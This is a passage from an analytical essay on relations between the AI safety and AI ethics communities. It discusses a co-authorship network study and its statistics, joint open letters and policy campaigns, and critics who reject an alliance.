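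This is some evidence against the idea, common on both sides, that their opponents have the wrong values. However, the optimists on the podcast include people such as Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and his views aren't those of the AI ethics community. The language models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Values were the kind of premise that speakers most often left unstated, so the method may have missed some disagreements about them.

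Häggström offers psychological explanations for the critics' views. He suggests that ethicists who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator films come to believe the joke, and that people used to seeing harm as something the privileged do to the marginalised have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this speculation, and like Cegłowski's remarks about cults, it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. His third suggestion is more useful because it criticises his own side. He thinks appeals to trillions of future people may have made the risk sound remote, when it would be enough to say that everyone now alive could be killed within years. That argument would also meet part of Loi and colleagues' objection, because it wouldn't rely on multiplying by endless future generations.

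### Who writes papers with whom

The best measurement of the divide between safety and ethics research comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Safety research had not crowded ethics out of these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in ethics, which may have raised the ethics count.

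Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen their partners without regard to side, about 49 of the 100 would have been mixed.

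That is a large gap, but the three figures are consistent only if every author belongs to one side or the other, and 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the network had done some work in both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, "over four out of five" exaggerates how separate the fields are.

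Their other main finding is that the connection between the two fields depends on a few well-connected people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. To see what count to expect by chance, they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors and counted again.

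| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs joined within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly differ between the columns. Most chains run through a few people because of how this co-author network is built, whatever the people in it study. Roytburg and Miller also call the links fragile, because no chains ran through the top 1% after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. The same happened with shuffled labels. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though a modest one.

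Co-authorship is also a narrow measure. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and use one another's work without writing a paper together. They would like more direct cooperation, such as tests of whether a model is both hard to misuse and fair to different groups. They also suggest that AI safety methods for examining the inside of a model could help auditors look for bias.

### Joint campaigns and refusals

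People in AI safety often call for an alliance with these critics. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when users were already getting it to produce racist insults and drug recipes, Scott Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them "need to get on the same side right away". He argued that companies couldn't control their models, so neither group was getting what it wanted. Häggström agrees, and sees people who want to speed up AI as the natural opponents of both groups.

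Joint action by safety researchers and their critics has worked best on narrow demands. Bristow and colleagues list open letters up to 2024 that drew support from both sides, on bringing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, which has documented police use of facial recognition for years, joined more than 100 other organisations in opposing the plan. Amodei opposed it too. The plan threatened laws on both biased hiring and catastrophic risk, so its opponents didn't have to agree on what is wrong with AI. The Senate removed the plan from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

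Wider statements followed. That September, more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. The organisers' examples included mass surveillance and machines that copy themselves. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its introduction mentioned lost civil liberties alongside extinction, but the demand concerned only superintelligence, so signing it would not advance a campaign against surveillance.

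People who sign the same letter may also disagree about the risks of AI. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the 2023 letter on pausing AI development as a sign that the AI safety and AI ethics communities share a critique. Bristow and colleagues say the same letter led to an open quarrel, because AI ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing.

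Some critics reject an alliance on principle. Émile Torres argued in a 2024 podcast that people in AI safety who want to slow AI down share their intellectual roots with those who want to speed it up, and will rejoin them once they believe they can control a superintelligent machine. Häggström finds this too suspicious but concedes that it has some basis, since the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings and keep racing to build the technology. He objects more strongly to how Gebru and Torres argue. He says their paper on TESCREAL quoted Hinton's view that superintelligence is a more serious threat than discrimination, but cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent action.

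In 2025, Loi and colleagues gave a different reason for not engaging with longtermists. They accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermists use methods that give overwhelming weight to preventing extinction, because present harms will always count for less. This is a fair objection to longtermists who reason that way, but not everyone who fears superintelligence does. Bristow and colleagues believe that most people on both sides would cooperate in return for reasonable concessions. Some ethicists, for example, have asked for an acknowledgement that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.
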